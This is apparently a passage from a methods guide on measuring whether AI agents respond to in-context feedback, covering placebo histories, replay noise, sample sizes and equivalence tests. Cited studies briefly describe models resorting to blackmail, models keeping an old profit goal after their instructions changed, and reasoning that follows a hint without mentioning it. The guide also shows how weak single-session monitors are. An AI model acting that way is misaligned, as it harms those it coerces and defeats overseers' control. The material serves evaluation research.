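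Blind resampling and code with failed tests each solved 26 units, 20 of which the other approach didn't solve. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, so one approach may still be better than the other. The result does show that real feedback can beat a placebo without beating a fresh start. Models that saw only their failing code solved 8 units, and adding the failed tests brought the total back to 26. The instruction alone had little effect, so the harm came from the code or from the longer prompt. Gumaan's finding that models copy their own failed calls would fit the first explanation, but İşcan did not separate the two.

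The advantage over the placebo was not stable. In a separate sample of 60 units, the placebo was ahead by 2. İşcan later ran 69 units in which an earlier attempt had passed at least a third of the public tests, and feedback from failed tests was ahead of the placebo by one unit. Both samples are small, so they cast doubt on the +15 advantage without disproving it. All the models were also far smaller than those behind most commercial agents, and the experiments used only tasks the models had repeatedly failed.

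### Translating requirements into temporal logic

Feedback made a much larger difference in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026). Models translated written requirements into signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities must behave over time. The software turned each formula back into plain language, and a language model acting as the user accepted it or wrote a correction. One requirement was that a projector blind remain closed for the next five minutes. The first formula required only that the blind be closed at some moment in that period. The simulated user replied that it must stay closed throughout, and the next formula was right.

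Ye and Yin tested whether the content of the corrections mattered by replacing each one with a message that the formula was wrong and a request for another attempt.

| Model | Bare retry | Informative feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.5% | 44.0% | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 76.0% | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.0% | 98.0% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 99.5% | 9.6 |

Bare retries seem to have helped very little. In the main experiment, the same models translated 17.6%, 45.2%, 86.4% and 88.6% of requirements correctly on the first try. That experiment used a different sample of requirements, so the comparison is rough.

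Some corrections also supplied information missing from the original requirement. If a requirement left out a time limit, for example, the simulated user could supply it from an expert's completed version, but the model could not recover it by retrying. Such requirements made up 8.6% of the main sample. If this test's sample had a similar mix, missing information could account for most of the advantage in the two stronger models, but only about a third of it in the two weaker ones.

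The retry message was also much shorter than a typical correction and didn't restate any part of the requirement. Ye and Yin didn't try a correction borrowed from another requirement, which would have controlled for length and style.

### What could reconcile the findings

Model size doesn't explain why the three studies differ. Ye and Yin found their largest gains in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but Liang and colleagues found no clear gain in models of 7 and 9 billion. İşcan found a clear gain, at least in the main sample, in models smaller than any of these.

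The amount of usable information in the feedback fits the results better. A correction from "at some moment" to "throughout" shows the model almost exactly what to change. A failed test gives the right answer for one input, but the model still has to work out why its program was wrong. The code names in Liang and colleagues' experiment probably help least, because the model can't see what is wrong with the programs they refer to.

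*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. Models had up to ten attempts at problems in mathematics, programming, linguistics and visual puzzles. On Olympiad mathematics, they reached 43.9% when retrying without feedback, 48.6% with feedback they wrote themselves, and 60.5% with the best available teacher. Across the four sets of problems, the best teachers added roughly 9 to 17 points over retrying alone, while a model's own feedback added little on most of them. Feedback seems to help most when it contains something the model could not have worked out alone. The best-teacher figures are probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of several teachers for each model also selects for luck. The results also depended more on which model received the feedback than on which one wrote it, consistent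 with what Gehring and colleagues found about training.

The controls also differ in how much of the feedback they keep. Liang and colleagues' placebo keeps the count of faults caught and falsifies only the details, İşcan's removes every fact about the task, and Ye and Yin's retry message leaves out nearly all the text. A control that removes more can produce a larger difference, even with the same models and feedback.

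An experiment on a single task could separate these explanations. In the temporal-logic task, for instance, the feedback could be a bare verdict, a verdict that identifies the wrong part of the formula, or a full correction. Each of the two longer kinds would be compared with feedback of the same length borrowed from another requirement, and blind resampling would get the same number of attempts. Every requirement would have to be complete, so that the feedback couldn't supply missing facts. If length and style produced Ye and Yin's result, borrowed corrections should work nearly as well as real ones. If usable information produced it, the advantage of real over borrowed feedback should be larger for full corrections than for feedback that only locates the error.

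Such an experiment should also record the model's next action, since feedback can change what the model does without leading to success. If a model replaces the operator named in a correction with another wrong one, it has responded to the feedback but still fails. Success rates alone would not distinguish it from the untrained models in Gehring and colleagues' study, which often resubmitted the same program after seeing its errors.

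## Comparing the outputs against random variation

Suppose the agent asks for a receipt in 80 of 100 samples after the real comments and in 50 of 100 after neutral acknowledgements. The tester can attribute the difference to the comments only if it exceeds the noise floor, so the first step is to measure how much sets of replays of the unaltered history differ from each other.

### Measuring the noise floor

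If the agent's true rate is 80%, two sets of 100 samples will differ by more than 11 percentage points about one time in twenty. If the true rate is 50%, they will differ by more than 14 points equally often. Random variation is therefore largest for decisions where the agent is undecided, which are also the decisions that feedback has the most room to change.

In continued replays, small differences can grow from one action to the next. *The Replay Gap* measured this for coding agents at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token and should in theory repeat itself exactly. It restarted each recorded run partway through, let the same model continue, and used edit distance to compare the new commands with the recorded ones. This distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of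 the longer list.

| Model and starting point | Replays that diverged | Mean edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 30% of the way through | 95.5% | 0.67 |
| 4 billion parameters, 70% of the way through | 90.1% | 0.49 |
| 14 billion parameters, 30% of the way through | 53.3% | 0.23 |
| 14 billion parameters, 70% of the way through | 50.0% | 0.16 |

The two models' weights were also in different compressed formats (FP8 for the smaller and AWQ for the larger), so the comparison doesn't show whether size or format made the difference. More than 90% of the smaller model's runs would differ from the recording even if an edit had no effect, so edited replays have to be compared with unaltered replays, as in Canale and Soulis's protocol.

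One-step replays have less random variation. Among the early restarts, the first command differed from the recording in 35% of cases for the smaller model and 6% for the larger.

The unaltered replays can also test the analysis. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took two independent samples from each of 40 model configurations and compared them as if they came from different models. On questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. In a feedback test, the tester can label half of the unaltered replays "altered" and run the full analysis. If it reports effects in many more than 5% of such comparisons, the analysis is faulty.

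A few comparisons without a false alarm are weak evidence that the analysis is sound. Şenol gives the upper 95% confidence bound on the true false-alarm rate after *n* such comparisons as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This bound is 22% after 12 comparisons and first falls below 5% after 59.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

The same prompt can get slightly different token probabilities depending on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch changes the order in which it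 adds numbers.

These differences are usually in the last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the output when two tokens have nearly the same score, because the top choice can then flip. After a flip, the model continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines sampled 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change lengthened a test on a smaller model from 26 to 42 seconds. Testers can make this change if they run an open-weight model themselves, but not if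 they use a commercial service.

Rounding also affects sampling at ordinary temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities across repeated runs of four models. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. The randomness of sampling itself, though, is usually far larger than these fluctuations.

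A replay should use the temperature of the original session. Lowering the temperature can reduce the number of samples needed, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of the study. Suppose the agent's choice is a single token. At temperature 0, an agent that would have asked for a receipt 80% of the time and one that would have asked 55% of the time both always ask, so a 25-point effect disappears. A fall from 52% to 48% becomes a fall from 100% to 0%. The agent may also perform differently at a lower temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one coding model that solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

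### Choosing what to compare

| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of a coded action | A rule for sorting replies, such as "asks for a receipt" | Changes within a category, such as a harsher tone |
| Log-probability of a fixed action | Token probabilities from the provider | The same action in different words |
| Distance between output distributions | Many full replies from each version | The direction and meaning of the change |
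| Edit distance | Sequences of commands or a text to compare | Whether the differences matter |
| Judge's score | Another model and a scoring guide | Changes that the judge doesn't recognize |

**Coded actions and log-probabilities.** The rate of a coded action is easy to interpret but takes many samples to estimate. If the choice depends on one token, such as the start of a tool's name, the model's probability for that token gives the rate directly, without sampling noise. Gumaan's tests do this, but Miller points out that it doesn't work for models that reason before acting. Their probability of acting depends on the particular reasoning they have just sampled.

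Many services also don't provide the probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter. The probabilities fluctuated between identical requests, but averages over ten requests were enough to detect changes to a model as small as one step of fine-tuning. In a feedback test, almost any edit to the context will shift some probabilities, so a detectable shift is little evidence that the agent adapted, and the tester needs to report its size.

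**Distances between distributions.** A tester may want to detect changes that no coding rule anticipated. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, which requires only sampled text:

*D* = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are replies from one version, *z* and *z*′ are replies from the other, and *k* measures how similar two replies are. The distance is large when replies from the same version are more alike than replies from different versions.

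The choice of *k* determines what the test can detect. If *k* is 1 when both replies ask for a receipt and 0 otherwise, *D* is the squared difference between the two rates, or 0.09 for 0.80 and 0.50. Counting exact matches between whole replies can in principle detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no matches. Gao and colleagues got better results by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. With about ten samples for each of 25 prompts, their test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes that providers might make to a model, such as compressing its weights. It was much weaker at detecting a milder form of compression.

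The edit distance in *The Replay Gap* treats two commands as different unless they match exactly, so a trivial rewording counts as much as a change of plan. The distance also cannot exceed 1, so if unaltered replays already differ by 0.67, an edit to the history can add at most 0.33. The paper therefore also reports how many replays diverged and at which action.

Empty outputs can make runs look more alike than they are. A simple comparison counted two runs as identical when neither submitted any code. Excluding such pairs lowered the share of identical submissions in one set of the paper's runs to between 0.60 and 0.67 for late restarts and to zero for early ones.

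A judge can score qualities that are hard to code, such as politeness, but it adds noise. When Kaplan's scoring model labelled 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons. The judge mattered more in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images. Rescoring the same recorded runs gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points for two models, while rerunning the agents gave 1.21 and 0.70. These figures are rough because each comes from three repetitions, but they suggest that judge noise can be about as large as the agent's own.

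If the judge's bias is the same for both versions, it cancels when the tester subtracts one version's score from the other's. To keep the bias the same, the tester should show the judge only the pending request and the reply. A judge that can read the supervisor's complaints might score the agent more strictly because of them.

For the refund test, the best main measure is how often the agent asks for a receipt, because that is the behaviour the operator cares about. Log-probabilities can help detect small effects, and a distance between distributions can reveal changes that the coding rule doesn't cover.

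### Pairing the two versions

The tester should run both versions at every decision point, subtract one rate from the other there, and then average the differences. For two average scores *A* and *B*, the variance of the difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

Some requests make the agent ask for a receipt whatever the comments say, and others rarely do. This raises the covariance between the versions, so pairing makes the estimate more precise. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

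The two versions can also share their random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) does this when comparing different models. A common way to sample a token is to add a random number to each token's log-probability and pick the highest total. Sharing these random numbers leaves the probability of each version's replies unchanged, but makes the two versions choose the same token more often.

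Suppose the choice is one token with two options, and the two versions ask at rates of 0.80 and 0.50. With shared random numbers, they disagree in only 30% of pairs. The variance of the per-pair difference falls from 0.41 to 0.21, so the tester needs about half as many samples.

Real replies are longer, and the benefit shrinks once the two texts diverge. On benchmark questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues still needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The method requires control of the random seed and helps only if the two versions' scores are positively correlated.

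### How many samples to take

With 100 independent samples per version and rates of 0.80 and 0.50, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 100) = 0.064

The 95% interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.064, or about 0.30 ± 0.13. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, although the true effect could be anywhere from 17 to 43 percentage points.

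Small effects need far more samples. To detect a difference δ between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²

The 1.96 keeps the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size (its power). For rates of 0.80 and 0.50, *n* is 36 samples per version. Distinguishing the rate after neutral acknowledgements (0.50) from the rate after deleting the comments (0.46) takes about 2,400 samples per version. In the ideal case of a single token with two options, using the same random numbers for both versions would reduce this to about 190 pairs.

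Kaplan reports the smallest change that a study of a given size could detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors. For 100 samples per version and rates near 0.5, that is about 20 percentage points. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many samples.

### Many samples do not replace many sessions

However many samples the tester takes at one decision point, they describe only one recorded session, and the effect of the comments may differ in others. Miller separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. Applied to sessions, the standard error of the average effect is

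SE = √( (τ² + σ²/*K*) / *m* )

Here *m* is the number of sessions, *K* is the number of samples of each version per session, τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across sessions, and σ² is the sampling variance of one pair of replies. Increasing *K* reduces only the second term. The table assumes τ = 0.20 and σ² = 0.41, with one decision point per session and 1,000 samples of each version in total.

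| Sessions | Samples per version in each | 95% margin for the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±0.39 |
| 10 | 100 | ±0.13 |
| 50 | 20 | ±0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | ±0.06 |

A tester who ignored the variation between sessions would report a margin of ±0.04 in the top row, which is correct for the recorded session but about ten times too small for sessions in general. A single session also gives no information about τ, so the tester couldn't calculate the ±0.39. Since recording a session takes more resources than taking a sample, 50 sessions with 20 samples each may be a sensible compromise.

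Decision points from the same session share much of the same history, so they don't count as separate sessions. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large.

*Bootstrapping* by session deals with this problem without a formula:

1. Calculate the average difference between the two versions in each session.
2. Draw as many sessions as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the decision points and samples from a session together.
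3. Average the differences in the drawn sessions.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

With only a handful of sessions, this range tends to be too narrow. It also covers only the kinds of sessions in the sample. If all fifty sessions use the same twenty customers and the same supervisor, the result may not hold for other customers or supervisors.

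### Permutation tests and multiple comparisons

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. For one decision point, the tester pools the 200 replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 100, and calculates the difference each time. The *p*-value is the share of splits in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one. If the observed values are 0.80 and 0.50, almost no random split would produce a difference of 0.30. The same procedure works for edit distances, log-probabilities and the distance used by Gao and colleagues.

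For many sessions, the equivalent is the sign-flip test that Şenol applied to whole dialogues. If the comments have no effect, each session's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The tester flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five sessions have only 32 combinations of signs, so they can't give a two-sided *p*-value below 0.06, however many samples each contains, while six sessions can reach 0.03.

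Running many tests makes false positives more likely. If the comments have no effect and the tester checks twenty independent decision points at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears significant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each *p*-value must be below 0.0025. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

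These corrections must cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies them to all pairs of models. Correction can change the conclusion. Canale and Soulis compared 13 models in pairs, and none of the 78 differences remained statistically significant after correction. A tester can avoid much of the problem by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the average difference in the rate of asking for a receipt, and treating the rest as exploratory.

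### Showing that feedback made no difference

Suppose the real comments give a rate of 0.52 and the neutral acknowledgements 0.50, with 100 samples of each. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to +0.16. It includes both zero and effects large enough to matter, so the test is inconclusive.

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the tester first chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The margin should depend on the decision the test will inform. If the operator would keep the supervisor for a 5-point effect but not for a smaller one, the margin is ±0.05. The whole confidence interval for the effect must then lie inside the margin, as in Liang and colleagues' placebo study. They used a 95% interval, but a 90% interval is the usual choice because it amounts to a separate 5% test against each end of the margin.

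If both versions have a true rate of 0.50, a test needs about 1,700 samples per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are equivalent within ±0.05. This figure doesn't account for variation between sessions.

The tester must set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the interval fits within. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference but states that this bound was not fixed before the measurements. The study therefore also reports the smallest range that contains each 90% interval, so readers can apply their own margin.

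### What one live session can reveal

An operator who doesn't replay a session sees only one reply to each request. In a session of twenty requests, comparing the first ten replies with the last ten could reliably detect only changes of about 60 points or more.

Longer sessions help less than one might expect. Şenol calculated the smallest fall in accuracy that a monitor could detect from an average over recent turns:

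δ ≥ (*z*₁₋α σ₀ + *z*β σ₁) / √(*mW*)

Here *W* is the number of turns in the average and *m* is the number of conversations the monitor pools. σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single result before and after accuracy falls, and the *z* values set the false-alarm rate and the power. With an initial accuracy of 80%, a 20-turn average, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. These figures assume that the monitor checks once. If it checks at each of 67 turns and adjusts for the repeated checks, the smallest detectable fall for one conversation rises to 38 points.

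The detectors that Şenol simulated did worse than this limit. In a single stream of 100 turns, they had an 80% chance of detecting a change within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 points. The study's actual changes in task difficulty lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable fall to about 20 points, and pooling eighteen reduced it to 10.

The study monitored accuracy, but the same calculation applies to how often an agent asks for a receipt. If a supervisor's comments raised that rate by 30 percentage points, an operator watching one session would probably miss the change. Replaying one decision point 36 times for each version would usually be enough to detect the change there.

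## Reading the results across versions of the history

At request 15, the agent asks for a receipt in 80% of samples when the history contains the real comments, 55% when it contains comments borrowed from another session, 50% when it contains neutral acknowledgements, and 46% when the comments are deleted. The tester can compare these rates to infer which property of the feedback influenced the agent.

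### Patterns and conclusions

In the table below, "removal" covers both deletion and neutral acknowledgements. The rates are invented, and each row shows them in the order real, placebo, removal.

| Pattern | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Real differs from both placebo and removal, which agree | 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 | The content of the feedback matters |
| Real and placebo agree, removal differs | 0.80, 0.80, 0.50 | The presence or format of the feedback matters, or something else that the placebo kept |
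| All three differ | 0.80, 0.65, 0.50 | Both content and presence matter |
| Real and removal agree, placebo differs | 0.50, 0.35, 0.50 | The placebo has an effect of its own, or the effects of content and presence cancel |
| All three agree | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | The test detected no direct effect |

Two rates "agree" only if they pass an equivalence test. With 200 samples of each version, the rate was 0.25 higher with the real comments than with the borrowed ones (95% interval 0.16 to 0.34), so the content of the comments matters. The rate was only 0.05 higher with the borrowed comments than with the neutral acknowledgements, which could be due to chance, so the presence of this supervisor's comments may or may not also have a small effect.

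The meaning of "content" depends on the placebo. Here the placebo is borrowed comments that still complain about missing receipts, so the 0.25 difference reflects how well the real comments fit the agent's own replies. If the placebo were meaningless filler, the word "receipt" alone could produce the same difference.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) illustrates the case where content matters. Verified experience from earlier work helped coding agents with new tasks. A control replaced that experience with an unrelated passage about a woman cooking dumplings and a sleeping cat. With this passage, three models solved 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 percentage points fewer tasks than with no added text, and the intervals for all three differences included zero. The passage was shorter than the experience it replaced, so the control does not fully rule out an effect of length.

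The content of the history can also make performance worse. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026) gave driving agents examples retrieved from earlier drives, using ten separate pools. Two retrieval methods did worse on average than no memory, and significantly worse than irrelevant filler of the same length. An ordinary study would have reported only one pool, which for both methods was the best of the ten. Comparing that pool only with no memory would have shown a gain.

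### Lessons that worked even as filler

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that store experience from earlier tasks and read it before new ones. The comparison between versions works the same way as in a test of in-session adaptation, although the stored experience outlasts a session.

Of the four frameworks studied, ExpeL collects its experience in advance, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory add to theirs as they work. G-Memory serves teams of agents. Stored experience is either *raw* (a step-by-step record of an earlier attempt) or *condensed* (a short list of lessons drawn from such attempts). ReasoningBank supplies only lessons, so it provides the clearest test of whether agents use them.

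Besides removing the lessons completely, Zhao and colleagues altered them in four ways:

| Version | What the agent saw under the heading |
|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing |
| Corrupt | The lessons, with some words missing or replaced by error markers |
| Irrelevant | General remarks, such as that literature has various genres |
| Filler | Strings of symbols, such as dollar signs and asterisks |

Gemini 2.5 Flash used lessons from ReasoningBank in tasks on four kinds of website, namely a shop, a content management system, a discussion forum and a map. Removing the lessons lowered its success rate on all four. Corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or filler, hardly lowered it and sometimes raised it slightly. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models were similarly insensitive to these changes. This matches the pattern in the table where real and placebo histories give similar results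 but removal gives a different one, so having some text in that place seems to matter more than what the text contains.

The evidence is weaker for the corrupted lessons than for the filler. In the published example, a lesson about checking a person's exact name in ambiguous search results is still readable after the corruption, so an agent could still follow it. The heading is another possible cause. In the examples, it stays above irrelevant remarks and filler but disappears with complete removal, so agents may be responding to being told that they have relevant experience.

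Each website also had only 106 to 187 tasks. With a success rate near 45%, the 95% margin for the difference between two versions would be roughly 10 to 14 points if the versions were independent. The actual margin is somewhat smaller because the versions share tasks. Results from a single website therefore can't show that the lessons and the filler are equivalent. The evidence for equivalence is that the pattern repeats across websites and models.

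Changing the records of raw experience gave a different result. A G-Memory team running on GPT-5.2 completed 75.4% of 134 household tasks in a text simulation. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the steps within the records that the agents had collected, the success rate fell to 47.0%. With Qwen3-235B, replacing the records with unrelated ones lowered the rate from 78.4% to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%. The Qwen3-235B agents therefore depended on the content of the records but hardly at all on the content of the lessons.

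In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which supply both raw records and lessons, even removing the lessons made little difference on most tasks. Altering the raw records also made little difference on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In one set, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly, and between 63 and 65 after every alteration of the records or the lessons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model already knew enough to answer. A feedback test has the same limit on requests where the agent would ask for a receipt even without the feedback.

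### Real sessions that any other session could replace

CONTEXTECHO, the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, shows how using a placebo closer to the real session can change a conclusion. In the benchmark, real coding sessions weakened models' usual assistant manner. The main questions were about the model itself, such as its favourite programming language. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 means a typical assistant's answer, such as that it has no personal preferences. The gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means the session weakened the assistant manner.

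The filler had the same number of characters as the session and was divided into turns the same way. Among the 22 models tested at all twelve positions in one long session, the average gap ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. On questions with factual answers, such as what 7 times 8 is, 21 of 22 models showed no gap, so the sessions did not lower scores on every kind of question.

Ding and colleagues then extended the test to 57 sessions, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, and compared several kinds of context:

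| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Fresh start minus real session | 0.684 |
| Meaningless filler minus real session | 0.200 |
| Shuffled session compared with real session | 0.018, interval includes zero |
| Unrelated session compared with real session | 0.013, interval includes zero |

The filler comparison suggests that about 0.48 of the 0.684-point shift would have followed any long text. The other 0.20 depends on the text being a real session, but not on which session it is or the order of its events. With only the fresh start for comparison, a tester might mistake all 0.684 points for a response to what happened in the session. Ding and colleagues therefore do not attribute the shift to any session's particular history. They describe only a change in the model's observable manner, and do not claim that the model has a lasting identity or that some hidden persona has changed.

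Even the 0.20 is uncertain. When five models judged the larger set of answers, their average gaps ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so they disagreed about the direction. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a session that Claude had produced, so other companies' models may simply have imitated Claude's manner. The sessions contained feedback, but no version removed only the feedback, so the study doesn't show whether it contributed.

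In further experiments by Ding and colleagues, the same insertion produced different patterns in the model's manner and its compliance with output formats. The insertion was a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without preferences, then demonstrated a terse answer. The placebo had the same four turns but asked for a unit conversion. The average score for assistant manner was 1.54 with no insertion, 2.00 with the placebo and 2.91 with the reminder, so the reminder's content had an effect beyond the smaller effect of inserting anything. In a separate test of strict output formats, the placebo did about as well as the reminder: the model complied in 82.1% of cases with no insertion, 89.4% with the placebo and 90.2% with the reminder. A tester who measures both an agent's tone and its actions may therefore need to draw a different conclusion about each.

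### Feedback that the record repeats

Removing the comments may not change the agent's behavior if the task state contains the same information. Suppose another shop's system prompt includes the rule that refunds above $50 require a receipt, and the supervisor's comments repeat it. If a tester removes only the comments, the rule is still in the prompt, and the agent still asks for a receipt.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, give this problem a precise form. They score each part of a context, *C*ᵢ, by the information it provides about the model's output *T* when the rest of the context, *C*₋ᵢ, is already known:

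Δᵢ = *I*( *C*ᵢ ; *T* | *C*₋ᵢ )

If two parts are exact duplicates, each scores zero because the other already supplies its content. Sengupta and colleagues want this property because it keeps repeated text from getting extra credit. In a test of feedback, however, a zero could mean either that the agent ignored the comment or that it had the same information from elsewhere.

The remedy is to remove the comments and the repeated information both separately and together. For the second shop, the results might look like this:

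| | Real comments | Neutral acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Rule removed from the prompt | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Removing either the rule or the critical comments alone changes the rate at which the agent asks for receipts by at most 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.30. The comments are enough to make the agent ask for receipts, but they aren't needed while the rule is in the prompt. A tester who keeps the rule in both versions to isolate the effect of the comments can conclude only that they add nothing when the agent already has the rule.

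The agent can also restore the missing information itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed sentences from the written reasoning of four models in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The models often wrote a similar sentence later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. They called the number of attempts the idea's *resilience*. Simple removal had made all types of sentence look about equally important, but when the ideas were fully absent, sentences that set out a plan had the larger effects and statements about self-preservation had almost none.

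Copying this method directly would bias the refund test. Discarding every replay in which the agent mentions receipts would leave mostly replays in which it doesn't ask for one, so the rate would fall even if the comments had no effect. It is safer to keep all the replays and report how often the agent arrives at the rule without the comments.

### Influence that remains in earlier actions

After the tester removes feedback from the history, its influence can remain in the agent's recorded replies. In the refund example, this influence adds 0.08 to the rate.

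The effect can be much larger. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for 15 steps with instructions to maximize profit. They then changed the goal in the original system prompt to minimizing emissions, kept the earlier steps in the context, and ran the models for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with reasoning turned on usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

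Their history may not be the only reason, because messages in the simulation also pressed them to abandon the new goal. But the result shows how a tester could edit an instruction, see no change and wrongly conclude that the instruction never mattered. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, found a similar effect with stored memory in a small experiment on five tasks. After Tallam restored an agent's original self-description but kept the memory it had built up under the edited description, 68% of the shift in its behaviour remained.

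Searching for words from the feedback can miss this influence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. When they placed that reasoning after the same question without the hint, the model chose the hinted answer more often, and the effect grew as they included more of the reasoning.

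To measure how the agent's earlier replies affect its later behavior, a tester can record some sessions with the real comments and others with neutral acknowledgements. At request 15, the tester pairs each set of replies once with the real comments and once with the neutral ones. Comparing the agent's behavior between the two sets of replies, with the comments held constant, shows the effect of the earlier replies. Some pairings will be unnatural, but rerunning the whole session avoids this.

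### Replies to missing comments and records that don't fit

When the tester deletes a comment, the agent's next reply may still refer to it. For example, "You're right, I should have checked" makes no sense directly after a customer's message about a kettle. The agent might become more cautious because the conversation seems incomplete, and the tester would wrongly attribute that caution to the loss of the feedback itself.

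Replacing the comment with an acknowledgement helps only if the reply still makes sense after it. Otherwise, the tester should cut the phrase that refers to the comment from both the real and the altered versions. To check whether the cut itself has an effect, the tester can also run a version with the real comments and uncut replies. If many replies refer to the comments, the tester can also report the effect separately for decision points whose history contains no such references.

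A record can also be implausible even when none of its references are broken. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing ideas such as doubt or ethical concern into models' reasoning, to see whether these would prevent blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context had effects near zero. When the researchers instead had the model generate many possible sentences at that exact point and kept those with the intended meaning, the effects were larger and more consistent, and some kinds of sentence eliminated the behaviour.

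The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 11.4% of the resampled sentences had no visible effect on the text just after them, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% of the other insertions. But the resampled sentences changed the model's plan only slightly more often, in 67.4% of cases compared with 62.0% to 64.7%. Macar and colleagues note that the other insertions often seemed out of place, and that the models ignored or soon overrode them.

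Feedback comes from a supervisor rather than the model, so a plausible placebo is a comment that this supervisor might have written after the same reply. The tester can ask the supervisor to write several neutral comments for each reply and draw from them at random, instead of pasting "Noted" fourteen times. If the comments are borrowed from another session, it helps to choose one with similar requests. If a plausible placebo and a crude one give different results, the plausible one deserves more weight.

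### When the model detects the edit

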